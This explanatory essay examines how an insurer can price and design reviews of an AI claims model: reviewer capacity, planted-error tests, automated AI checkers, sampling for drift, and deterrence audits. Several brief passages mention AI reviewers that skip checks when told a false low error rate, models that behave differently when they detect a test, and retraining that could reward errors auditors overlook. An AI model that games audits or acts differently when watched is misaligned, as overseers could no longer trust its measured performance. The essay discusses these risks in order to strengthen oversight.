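Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The patent office expects examiners to work faster with each promotion. An examiner of artificial-intelligence patents has 45.1 hours for each application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 hours at the highest. Between those grades, examiners' grant rates rose by nearly 18 percentage points. Some of this rise could reflect experience, but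 nearly 8 points remained after the researchers controlled for years of service. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare.

Grant rates rose even after the earlier promotions, which cut the time allowed without reducing supervision. Senior examiners do work with less supervision, which might also make them more lenient.

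A higher grant rate does not prove more mistakes, since the junior examiners might have been too strict. However, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in the later version of the study that the extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, looked at patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them. They estimate that 50% more examination time would make such a patent 10 percentage points less likely to be invalid. The benefits, from cheaper drugs and fewer lawsuits, would far exceed the cost of the examiners' time. They extrapolate from the effects of promotions, but the result suggests that an organisation can lose money by rushing its reviews.

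Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on reviewers as a simple condition:

number of outputs × time per review ≤ reviewer time available.

If the left side is larger, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention than it needs. When this continues, review becomes nominal, and people sign off on decisions without really examining them.

If the insurer's $8 buys ten minutes of a reviewer's time, its 20,000 reviews take 3,333 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. If flagged claims doubled and the insurer hired no more reviewers, they could spend five minutes on each of the 40,000 claims or ten minutes on half of them.

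On Lijo's search curve, where an error is equally likely to turn up in any minute, a five-minute review would catch 55% of errors. Five-minute reviews of every claim would stop about 1,550 of the 2,800 errors, compared with 1,120 for full reviews of half the claims. But the curve applies only if the reviewer starts searching at once. If the reviewer needs four minutes to open and read the file, one minute is left to search. The catch rate then drops to 24%, and five-minute reviews of every claim stop about 660 errors. In that case, the insurer would do better to review half the claims fully and acknowledge that the rest are unchecked.

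Naito shows that hiring more reviewers may only delay the point at which they have more work than they can handle. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and the staff by a fixed number, the work eventually exceeds the staff's capacity. When work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once postpones that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted this model to data, and it concerns institutions that accept work from anyone. Patent applications in Japan, for example, reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The insurer is better protected because its customers can have only a limited number of burst pipes. It could still create the same problem by giving the model new kinds of decisions each year without adding reviewers.

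### Planting known errors

The insurer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting wrong decisions among the claims they see and counting how many they correct. It must ensure that the planted decisions never take effect. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, which is easily precise enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, a difference worth $280,000 a year. The extra reviews cost only $800, although preparing realistic cases will cost more. Planting 100 errors among 20,000 flagged claims would raise the share of wrong decisions only from 7% to about 7.5%, so reviewers would work under nearly normal conditions.

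It is difficult to plant errors that are hard enough to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to discard the first version because the models found the errors too easily. Deleting text as well as altering it produced better errors, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The insurer's validation test of 1,500 claims should have turned up about 30 real errors, which it can reuse as long as its reviewers haven't seen them.

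Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) offer a good design to copy in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and planted 357 errors of four types, at three levels of severity. They split each paper's errors across three copies, with no more than four in any copy, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. The AI reviewers generally caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones.

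A catch rate therefore depends on which errors the tester chose to plant. If the insurer plants mostly obvious ones, the rate will be high but mean little. The insurer should also report separate catch rates for the rare $6,200 mistakes and the common $200 ones, because an overall rate would overstate the usefulness of reviewers who catch 90% of the $200 errors but only 30% of the $6,200 ones.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure their AI checker's catch rate. To measure false alarms without needing copies known to be free of mistakes, they ran the checker on published papers and examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of them to see how many were real. An insurer could do the same with its checker's alarms on live claims.

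Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Human reviewers who know that some errors are planted also have a reason to look harder. This is useful if the insurer plants errors all year, but if it announces a single test, the results may overstate how well its reviewers normally work.

### What an automated checker costs

A check by software costs far less than a check by a person. In Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors for $0.30 a paper, or about four cents per error caught. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 36 for less than half a cent a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, caught 57 for about $50 a paper, or $8.77 per error caught. Refine.ink also found some errors that the cheap models missed.

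The choice of model matters more than these prices. Zubeldia and colleagues found that three leading models given identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Two small models that other researchers had trained on peer reviews caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for.

The larger cost is the time people spend on false alarms. Suppose the insurer buys a checker that reads all 100,000 claims for $0.10 each and flags 70% of the wrong decisions. A person then reviews each alarm for $8 and corrects 80% of the real errors. This leaves 880 errors uncorrected, the same number as with the risk score, no matter how many false alarms there are. The rest of the bill depends on how often the checker flags a correct decision.

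| Right decisions that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Cost of software and reviews | Loss from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | $29,000 | $440,000 | $469,000 |
| 5% | 4,900 | $60,000 | $440,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | 19,600 | $178,000 | $440,000 | $618,000 |

The software costs only $10,000 in every row. The checker has a lower total cost than the risk score's $600,000 as long as it wrongly flags less than about 18% of correct decisions.

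If the checker raises alarms on 5% of right decisions, only 1,400 of its 6,300 alarms (22%) are real, because the model makes so many more right decisions than wrong ones. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in nearly four alarms out of five may start to dismiss them, and then the 80% catch rate will fall. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most of their systems, with mathematics as the main source of false positives. The meaning of such a figure depends on what it is a share of. If 10% of a checker's alarms are false, it wastes little time, but if it raises alarms on 10% of right decisions, most of its alarms about the insurer's claims will be false.

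*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a November 2026 simulation of food-benefit payments, compares flags from a hypothetical AI system with ordinary review on a larger scale. American states will soon have to pay part of these benefits if their payment error rates reach 6%. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above this level, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both brought the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

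Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so each correction takes about 7.8 minutes. Without a flag, a reviewer spends ten minutes on a whole category, such as earned income, and succeeds half the time. Each successful check would therefore take 20 minutes even if every category checked contained an error, and most categories contain none. But if only 22% of flags were real, as in the insurer's example, a correction from a flag would take 28 minutes.

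The results also depend on which errors the AI is assumed to detect. Across the assumptions tested, flags alone brought between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions below the limit. The simulation also leaves out the cost of building the system. The results are good reason to run a trial, and a state that ran one would want to measure first what share of the flags are real.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

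Since software checks are so cheap, an insurer might think of buying several. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they miss 4%. This is right only if their misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss an error is

0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

The following table applies this to the 1,400 errors in the insurer's flagged claims, where the first checker misses 280.

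| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Escaped errors | Yearly saving from the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 56 | $112,000 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 168 | $56,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 280 | $0 |

A second human review of all 20,000 claims would cost another $160,000. It would lose money even if it caught every error the first reviewer missed, because those errors cost only $140,000. Software at $0.10 a claim would cost $2,000, plus about $7,400 for false alarms if it objected to 5% of the correct decisions. The software would pay for itself unless it also missed nearly all the errors the first reviewer missed.

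Litvak's results show that real checkers are far from independent. If the eleven systems whose scores Litvak lists had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500. All eleven missed seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Pooling different systems still raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while running the same model again added none.

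In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated five checkers that were each wrong 35% of the time and took a majority vote. When the checkers' errors were independent, voting raised accuracy from about 66% to 77%. The gain shrank as the checkers shared more errors, and it disappeared when they shared all of them. When each checker was wrong 65% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 12 points because the majority was usually wrong.

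They also measured how much the errors of real AI checkers overlap. The overlap was 0.78 for repeated calls to one model, 0.54 for variants from the same family and 0.32 for models from different families. If we take the overlap as the chance that a second checker misses what the first has missed, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss about 16% if they were the same model and about 6% if they came from different families. Two other statistics in the comparison, which normally measure agreement, rise where they would be expected to fall, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The ranking also agrees with what Litvak found.

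A checker can also make the same errors as the model it checks. If the insurer has its claims model review its own decisions, the model may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. In Ahuja's tests, self-checking saved reviewers little extra work. Because the two can share errors, a catch rate measured on errors that a person invented may be too high. The checker might catch all of those but miss the claims model's own mistakes, so the insurer should test it on as many of the model's real errors as it can.

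Besides using a different model, it can help to give the checker different information. When Zubeldia and colleagues let a model run code to check the numbers in astrophysics papers, it found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% without code. Their own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. For the insurer, a checker that looks up the policy in the customer database should add more than another model rereading the same file.

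### Telling a checker the wrong error rate

An automated checker may also do less work if someone tells it that errors are rare. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures, and in some briefs Lijo had planted one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines from the companies' accounts one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, or 4.5% of ten hours, which is the break-even rate mentioned earlier.

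In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts were wrong, a rate of 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught all 12 errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 drafts and caught only three errors. On average, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of trouble later.

The reviewer followed its instructions correctly, since at 3% a full check isn't worth its cost. It also corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The only thing wrong was the number Lijo had given it. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did little to help. The reviewer often noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing anyway. It caught five of the 12 errors.

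This was a small test of one model with planted errors, and people may behave differently. But the mistake would be easy to make in practice. An insurer might tell its checker that the claims model is wrong 2% of the time, then have it review flagged claims, where the model is wrong 7% of the time. It would be safer to leave out the error rate and list the lookups that every review must include. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's performance, but warning the reviewer about it did not.

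Lijo also compared the stronger model working alone with a cheap drafting model plus a reviewer. Neither let an error through, but the drafter and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. An insurer should price a better model before paying for software to check a worse one.

All 540 sessions of the experiment would have cost $9.27 at list prices, less than two cents each, so an insurer could afford to run a similar test whenever it changes its checker's instructions.

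### Who checks the checker

Any checker can be wrong, so it seems to need a checker of its own, and so on without end. Naito raises this problem for proposals to have AI verify AI. If the person accountable for a decision approves it because an untested checker did, that person is signing off on something nobody has reviewed. Even companies with great expertise in AI can make mistakes in monitoring. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

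Adding checkers soon stops being worth the cost. After one review, the errors left in the insurer's flagged claims cost $140,000 a year. A second check that independently caught 80% of them would leave $28,000 a year, the most that a third could save. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, the second saves less, and a third of the same kind may save almost nothing.

The insurer can test its existing layer of checking instead of adding another. Planted errors suit this because the insurer already knows the right answers and needs no further expert to supply them. Somebody may still have to judge whether a checker's comments identify the planted error. Litvak used an AI model for this and spot-checked its verdicts. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, which all agreed 93.5% of the time, although models that share a blind spot can agree on a wrong verdict.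 The insurer can mostly avoid this judgment by recording what happens to the claim. If the reviewer lets through a planted payment that should have been refused, the reviewer has missed the error.

If one supplier sells the insurer both the model and the checker, the insurer should plant the errors itself, since the supplier would like the catch rate to look high. The insurer should also decide in advance to redesign the reviews or stop paying for them if reviewers' catch rate is below 23%, the rate at which reviewing flagged claims breaks even.

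Planted errors can reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. An insurer that never plants a claim with a missing document will not learn whether its reviewers would notice the omission.

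## Auditing a sample of decisions in operation

If the insurer reviews only its 20,000 riskiest claims, it relies on an old estimate that the model gets 0.75% of the other 80,000 wrong. At that rate, 600 errors would cost it $300,000 a year, about two thirds of its loss from escaped errors. Unless someone keeps checking a sample of those 80,000 claims, the insurer is guessing at most of its residual loss.

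### Why the sample must be random

The evidence an insurer gets without any effort is badly skewed. Suppose half of the 600 errors are wrongful refusals and one in five of those claimants complains. The insurer would receive 60 justified complaints, and using them to measure errors would put the error rate below 0.1%. Its reviewers' findings would overstate the rate. Reviewers get the claims with the worst risk scores and find errors in 7% of them, but applying that rate to all 100,000 claims would give 7,000 errors instead of 2,000. Asking an experienced auditor to pick out odd-looking files doesn't help either, since nobody knows how the error rate in those files compares with the rate in the rest.

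A random draw avoids this because every claim has a known chance of selection. Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 of the 80,000 unreviewed claims each year and pays $40 for an independent check of each, or $40,000 in all. If it finds the expected seven or eight errors, it can estimate the error rate at 0.75%, give or take about 0.5 percentage points, which puts the yearly loss on these claims between about $100,000 and $500,000. That range is wide, but the sample is large enough to reveal a rise to the 2% break-even rate, at which the insurer would expect 20 errors. If it treats 14 or more errors as an alarm, it will detect such a rise about 93% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

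As in validation, the insurer can sample some groups more heavily and weight the results. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends this when errors are rare, because most checks in a simple random sample are then wasted. If the insurer took about 43% of its sample from the flagged fifth of claims, it would need about 735 checks to estimate the model's overall error rate as precisely as 1,000 drawn evenly, saving roughly $10,600. It must still check some claims from every group, including the one that looks safest.

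### How often to sample

A yearly sample can measure a stable error rate but is poor at catching *drift*, a change in the model's performance or in the cases it receives. If a fault makes the model wrongly decide an extra 5% of unreviewed claims, it costs about $5,500 a day until someone stops it. The insurer can spread the same 1,000 checks over the year in several ways.

| Timing (illustrative) | Errors in a batch that raise the alarm | False alarms a year | Average days to detect the fault | Loss from the fault |
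|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 once a year | 14 | 0.02 | 183 | $1,000,000 |
| 250 a quarter | 6 | 0.05 | 46 | $250,000 |
| 83 a month | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | $110,000 |
| 19 a week | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | $110,000 |

Moving from yearly to monthly batches saves about $890,000 per fault and requires no extra checks. Switching again to weekly batches saves nothing more, because a batch of 19 contains too little evidence, so the alarm usually fails to go off the first time.

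Factories have faced this problem for much longer. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, set out the standard cost model, which dates back to Duncan's work in 1956. It adds up the costs of sampling, false alarms, repairs and bad output, then finds the plan with the lowest average cost. Montgomery, Heikes and Mance (1975), in *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, applied this approach to the share of defective items, a problem close to the insurer's.

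A simplified version needs only a few quantities. Let a batch of checks cost *S*, let *t* be the number of days between batches, and let *q* be the chance that a batch exposes a fault that is present. A fault starts on average halfway between two batches, and the insurer needs 1/*q* batches on average to find it, so the average delay is *t*(1/*q* − 1/2) days. If faults start at a rate of *f* a day and each costs *D* a day, the daily cost of sampling and faults together is

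*S*/*t* + *f* × *D* × *t*(1/*q* − 1/2).

More frequent batches increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*t** = √(*S* / (*f* × *D* × (1/*q* − 1/2))).

A batch of 83 checks costs $3,320 and exposes the fault about 86% of the time. If such faults occur once a year, the insurer should check a batch every 18 days. It would then spend about $67,000 a year on checks and lose about the same amount to the fault. If faults occur once in five years, the best interval is 41 days. The insurer has little evidence about the fault rate, but because the interval depends on the square root of that rate, a fivefold error in estimating it changes the interval by a factor of only 2.2.

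It can do better by using early results to choose how many more claims to check. Suppose it checks 19 claims a week and, whenever it finds one wrong, immediately checks 60 more, raising the alarm if at least two of those are wrong. It would find the fault in eight or nine days on average. Checks and losses together would cost about $105,000 a year, compared with $133,000 under the best fixed plan, and the two plans would raise about the same number of false alarms.

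Control charts that accumulate evidence across batches use a similar idea, but their costs are harder to calculate. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found that a formula many researchers had used for such charts was wrong by up to 20% in their tests, and they suggest simulating the plan instead.

### Changes in the inputs

Each check costs $40, but the insurer sees incoming claims for free. If its app starts prompting customers to attach six photographs, the insurer can see the change in the files the same day. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that such signals can speed up detection. If an organisation checks one decision in a hundred and a fault begins just after a check, 99 decisions pass before the next check can provide any evidence of it. Cao shows that no rule based only on the results of earlier checks can avoid this kind of delay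 in the worst case, but a rule that starts intensive checking when the inputs change can. The insurer checks one unreviewed claim in 80, so it would wait at most about nine hours for the next check if it spread its checks evenly. The time it needs to gather enough evidence therefore matters more than that wait.

A change in the inputs is a reason to check more decisions, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. Cao tested a model trained in California on data from elsewhere. The data from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's rule can also be expensive, because a harmless change can trigger checks of nearly every decision.

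The opposite mistake is to assume that the model is fine because its inputs look normal. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that ran without data on true outcomes gave a reliable warning. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models with the reverse result, in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

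Even a real rise in the error rate may not mean that the model has deteriorated. Suppose it gets 0.5% of valid claims and 5.5% of invalid ones wrong, and 5% of the unreviewed claims are invalid. Its overall error rate is then 0.75%. If a wave of fraud raises the invalid share to 15%, the overall rate rises to 1.25%, although the model's error rate on each kind of claim has not changed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore recommend tracking the rates for each class separately. The insurer still needs the overall rate to decide whether more review is worth its cost, and the separate rates help it judge whether to have the model repaired.

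### Outcomes that arrive late

The insurer can check a decision for $40 whenever it wants, because an assessor can judge the decision from the file. Many organisations have to wait for events, as when a lender learns that it misjudged a borrower only once the borrower stops paying. If the insurer had to wait too, each month's delay would add about $165,000 to the cost of the fault.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared alarms that received outcomes after different delays. When outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after performance began to fall. When they arrived a month late, it never went off, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the alarm had hardly any time to work. Late outcomes also slow recovery. In an experiment in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), the longest delay barely affected how soon the system detected a change, but recovery took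 78 time units instead of 54 because the system stayed in its cautious mode until it had confirmation.

Recent decisions look better than they are if an organisation counts a case as correct until it hears otherwise. One remedy is to compare cases of the same age, such as each month's loans six months after approval. Prati and de Faria instead count each pending case using the model's own probabilities until the true outcome arrives. This is only as accurate as those probabilities, and a fault that makes the model wrong may also make it overconfident. In their tests, the method corrected some measures only partly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly objects that a related method becomes less reliable when monitoring is most needed.

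### Outcomes nobody ever sees

Some decisions prevent the outcomes that would show whether they were right. If a lender's model refuses an applicant, nobody will find out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released them. It also cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent a credit model's accuracy for all applicants.

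Retraining on accepted cases can make matters worse. In a toy example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Because the model has no evidence about anyone else, retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed.

The insurer mostly avoids this problem with claims, because an assessor can examine a refused claim as easily as a paid one. It would have the problem if it used a model to decide whom to insure. The most direct remedy is to accept a few refused cases at random. For example, a lender might earn $300 on each loan that is repaid and lose $2,000 on each one that isn't, so that lending is profitable if fewer than 13% of borrowers default. Its model refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and it lends to a random 200 of them anyway. If 25% of the 200 default, the lender loses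 $55,000, and the result supports the model's refusals. If only 10% default, the lender makes $14,000 and learns that it has been giving up about $700,000 a year.

Without such an experiment, the lender has to rely on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values when the decision-maker may have used information missing from the data. A single estimate requires assuming that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance, and that among cases that look alike in the data, the accepted ones don't differ systematically from the refused ones. An algorithm that always refuses a certain kind of applicant violates the first assumption, and the lender's random loans would restore it.

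Where random acceptance would be dangerous or wrong, expert judgement may be the best substitute. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions can make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses real outcomes where they are clear and, for the other patients, experts' views on what would have happened. These views are imperfect, but without them the evaluation would have to leave those patients out.

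### Auditing people who can respond

Besides measuring errors, an audit of people can also change what they do, and a separate branch of economics studies how much auditing to buy for this purpose. In the model in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend 1979), only the owner of an asset knows what it has yielded unless somebody pays to verify it. An investor whose return depended on reported profits would have to keep checking, because the owner would have a reason to underreport them. Ordinary debt needs less checking because the owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor pays for verification only if the owner claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend offers this as one explanation of why simple debt is so common.

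The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png later showed that it is generally better to audit some reports at random, and to reward people whom an audit finds truthful. Suppose that on 10,000 of the insurer's claims, the customer could exaggerate the loss by $400. An audit costs $40 and always exposes the exaggeration. A customer who is caught has to give up the $400 and loses another $1,600 through a fine and a cancelled policy, so the total penalty is $2,000. Exaggerating does not pay if

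audit probability × penalty > gain,

which here means an audit probability above $400/$2,000, or 20%. Auditing every claim would cost $400,000, but auditing 21% of them at random would cost $84,000 and deter just as well. If audits caught only 80% of exaggerations, the insurer would have to audit more than 25%.

At an audit rate of 19%, exaggerating is slightly profitable, so if all customers calculated like this, they would all exaggerate. Real customers differ in what they stand to lose, so fraud would rise more gradually as audit spending fell. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that the best audit rate may then deter only some people, so remaining fraud does not in itself mean that the audits have failed.

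They also consider honest people whom an audit wrongly accuses. If this happened in 1% of the insurer's audits, auditing 21% of the claims would harm 21 honest customers a year, and auditing every claim would harm 100 without adding any deterrence. A firm that doesn't bear this harm will tend to prefer few audits and severe penalties, whereas a planner who counts it will prefer more audits and milder penalties.

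The best way to choose whom to audit also depends on whether the insurer wants to measure the model's errors or deter customers from lying. To measure errors, it can sample more where errors are likely. But if it tries to deter lying by auditing suspicious-looking customers more often, cheats will try to look less suspicious. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study decisions in which everyone above a certain score receives the same benefit. In this setting, the best policy is to audit with the same probability everyone who could have gained by lying, because customers would otherwise choose the lie that is checked least often. The exceptions are reports that are certainly true, which need no audit, and reports that are certainly false, which should always be audited.

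### Keeping to the plan

All this assumes that the insurer sticks to its audit rate. Once audits have deterred nearly everyone, each one costs $40 and recovers almost nothing, so a manager looking for savings will want to cut them. An audit recovers $400 if the claim is exaggerated and nothing otherwise, so on average it covers its cost only if at least 10% of claims are exaggerated. If customers know that the insurer reasons like this, exaggeration will settle at about 10% and cost the insurer $400,000 a year, as much as auditing every claim. Committing to audit 21% of claims would save it $316,000 a year.

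One solution is to put someone else in charge of the audits. Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) shows that a government can match the result of full commitment by handing tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. An insurer could similarly avoid judging its audit team by the money each audit recovers. The gain from commitment depends on the setting, and Di Porto has used Italian tax audit data to estimate the loss without commitment.

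In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) examine what a principal can guarantee by committing to a policy when people respond in the way that is worst for the principal. They consider principals that want to maximise their own gain or everyone's welfare, that pay for each audit or have a fixed budget, and that set audit rates in advance or adjust them to the pattern of reports. One of their examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only some applicants.

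In their simplest example, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. At an audit rate of one in four, people entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If they all lie, the principal's gain is 0.25. At a slightly higher rate, they all tell the truth, and its gain is almost 1.875. No rate is exactly optimal, because the principal can always do a little better by moving closer to one in four without reaching it. In practice, it should set the rate slightly above one in four.

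Under a fixed budget, each additional liar reduces everyone's chance of an audit, so lying can become safe because many people do it. If the insurer could afford only 1,500 audits for its 10,000 claims and everyone exaggerated, each customer would face a 15% chance of an audit and have no reason to stop. With more than 2,000 audits, the insurer can prevent this. Das and colleagues construct a policy that does so by concentrating audits on the highest claims whenever there are more of them than expected. The principal must know what honest reports would look like, which an insurer might not after a storm. Das and colleagues also find that when the principal pays for each audit instead, adjusting audit rates has no advantage over fixing them in advance, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

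A nearly optimal policy in their model can be found quickly. With *m* categories of report, the work grows in proportion to *m*², so it is feasible even with hundreds of categories. Other versions of the problem are much harder. Estornell and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, because it can be hard to determine who could have gained by lying. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Working out whether any policy would make everyone truthful is harder still. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find a similar difficulty when people can fake several overlapping things and the number of inspections has a hard limit, but not when the principal pays for each inspection instead. These difficulties hardly arise for an insurer with one simple rule, such as a maximum payment.

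### Inspecting a supplier's controls

A supplier can also respond to audits. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls, such as access restrictions or records of changes, and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault in one audit is

8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the auditor draws a new random set of eight controls each year, the chance of finding the fault within three audits is 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69. An auditor who inspects the same eight every year would almost certainly find a fault in one of them but would never find one in the other twelve.

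Rotating inspections so that every control is checked at least once in three years would raise the chance of detection to about 0.83. But a supplier that knew the rotation would know which controls it could neglect this year. Rotation is therefore better for finding honest mistakes, and random selection is safer if the supplier might neglect controls deliberately.

Darapaneni and colleagues also propose that a firm will comply when compliance costs less than the chance of punishment times the penalty. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a firm that neglects it risks losing 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. Compliance then pays if the chance of punishment is above about 3%. They conclude that the chance of detection usually matters more than the size of the fine. Automated checks could raise that chance cheaply by covering all 20 controls.

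### Where deterrence works on an algorithm

None of this changes how the claims model decides, so the insurer should choose how often to sample the model's decisions for errors based on what it can learn from the results. If several years of samples contain few errors and faults prove rare, it can sample less often. It can't cut back on audits of its customers just because they find no fraud, since the audits may be what deters it.

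Audits can still deter people who try to exploit the model. If customers discover that it rarely questions claims below $1,000, they may submit claims for $990. The insurer could train the model to ignore the amount, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that this throws away information useful for honest customers. Random audits may let the insurer keep using the amount.

The same applies to the supplier if the contract sets a penalty based on what the audits find. The insurer should then draw its sample after the model has made its decisions, and keep the selection secret until then, so the supplier can't treat the audited claims differently. This also helps with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the sampled decisions are ordinary ones that have already taken effect.

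The distinction is less clear if the supplier uses the audit results to retrain the model. Training could then reward the model for whatever satisfies the auditors, including errors they tend to overlook. The insurer can guard against this by withholding some audit results from the supplier and comparing the model's error rates on the shared and withheld cases.

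## Paying for outside audits and supplier guarantees

The insurer can learn from sampling how often the model is wrong, but very little about the supplier. The supplier may have skipped its own tests before the last update, or let too many people alter the software. The contract may give the insurer no right to inspect the supplier's work, and the insurer's claims staff might not recognise a problem if they saw one. The insurer can pay an outside auditor to inspect it, which is a monitoring cost. It can also ask the supplier for a guarantee. What the supplier spends on a guarantee, or on an audit to reassure its customers, is a bonding cost.

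### What an outside auditor adds

An auditor can examine confidential material and publish only a conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details secret and only experts can interpret them. Outsiders also have reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself.

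An outside audit of the model's error rate would mostly repeat the insurer's own sampling. An audit of the supplier's controls adds more. The auditor in the earlier example, who inspected eight of 20 controls, had a 32% chance of finding a given fault. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier has a fault that would cost the insurer $1,000,000, the audit is worth

0.1 × 0.32 × $1,000,000 = $32,000

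to the insurer, provided that the supplier corrects what the auditor finds. At a price of $75,000, the insurer should not buy it alone. But if the supplier has ten similar customers, the same audit is worth $320,000 to them together. The easiest way to share it is for the supplier to commission one audit and show the result to everyone, though this lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

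### What audits cost

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. One seller, Bias Audit USA, lists a price of $1,950 for a single tool (Langley 2026, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*). Pandologic, a recruitment-software company, had an auditor look for possible sources of bias in its algorithms and put the cost of this deeper examination at $20,000 to $75,000 (SHRM, *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*).

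The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to show that they meet its standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes two ways to do this, an internal assessment and a third-party assessment. Most suppliers can assess themselves, according to *EU AI Act statistics*, a page by a company that sells audits.

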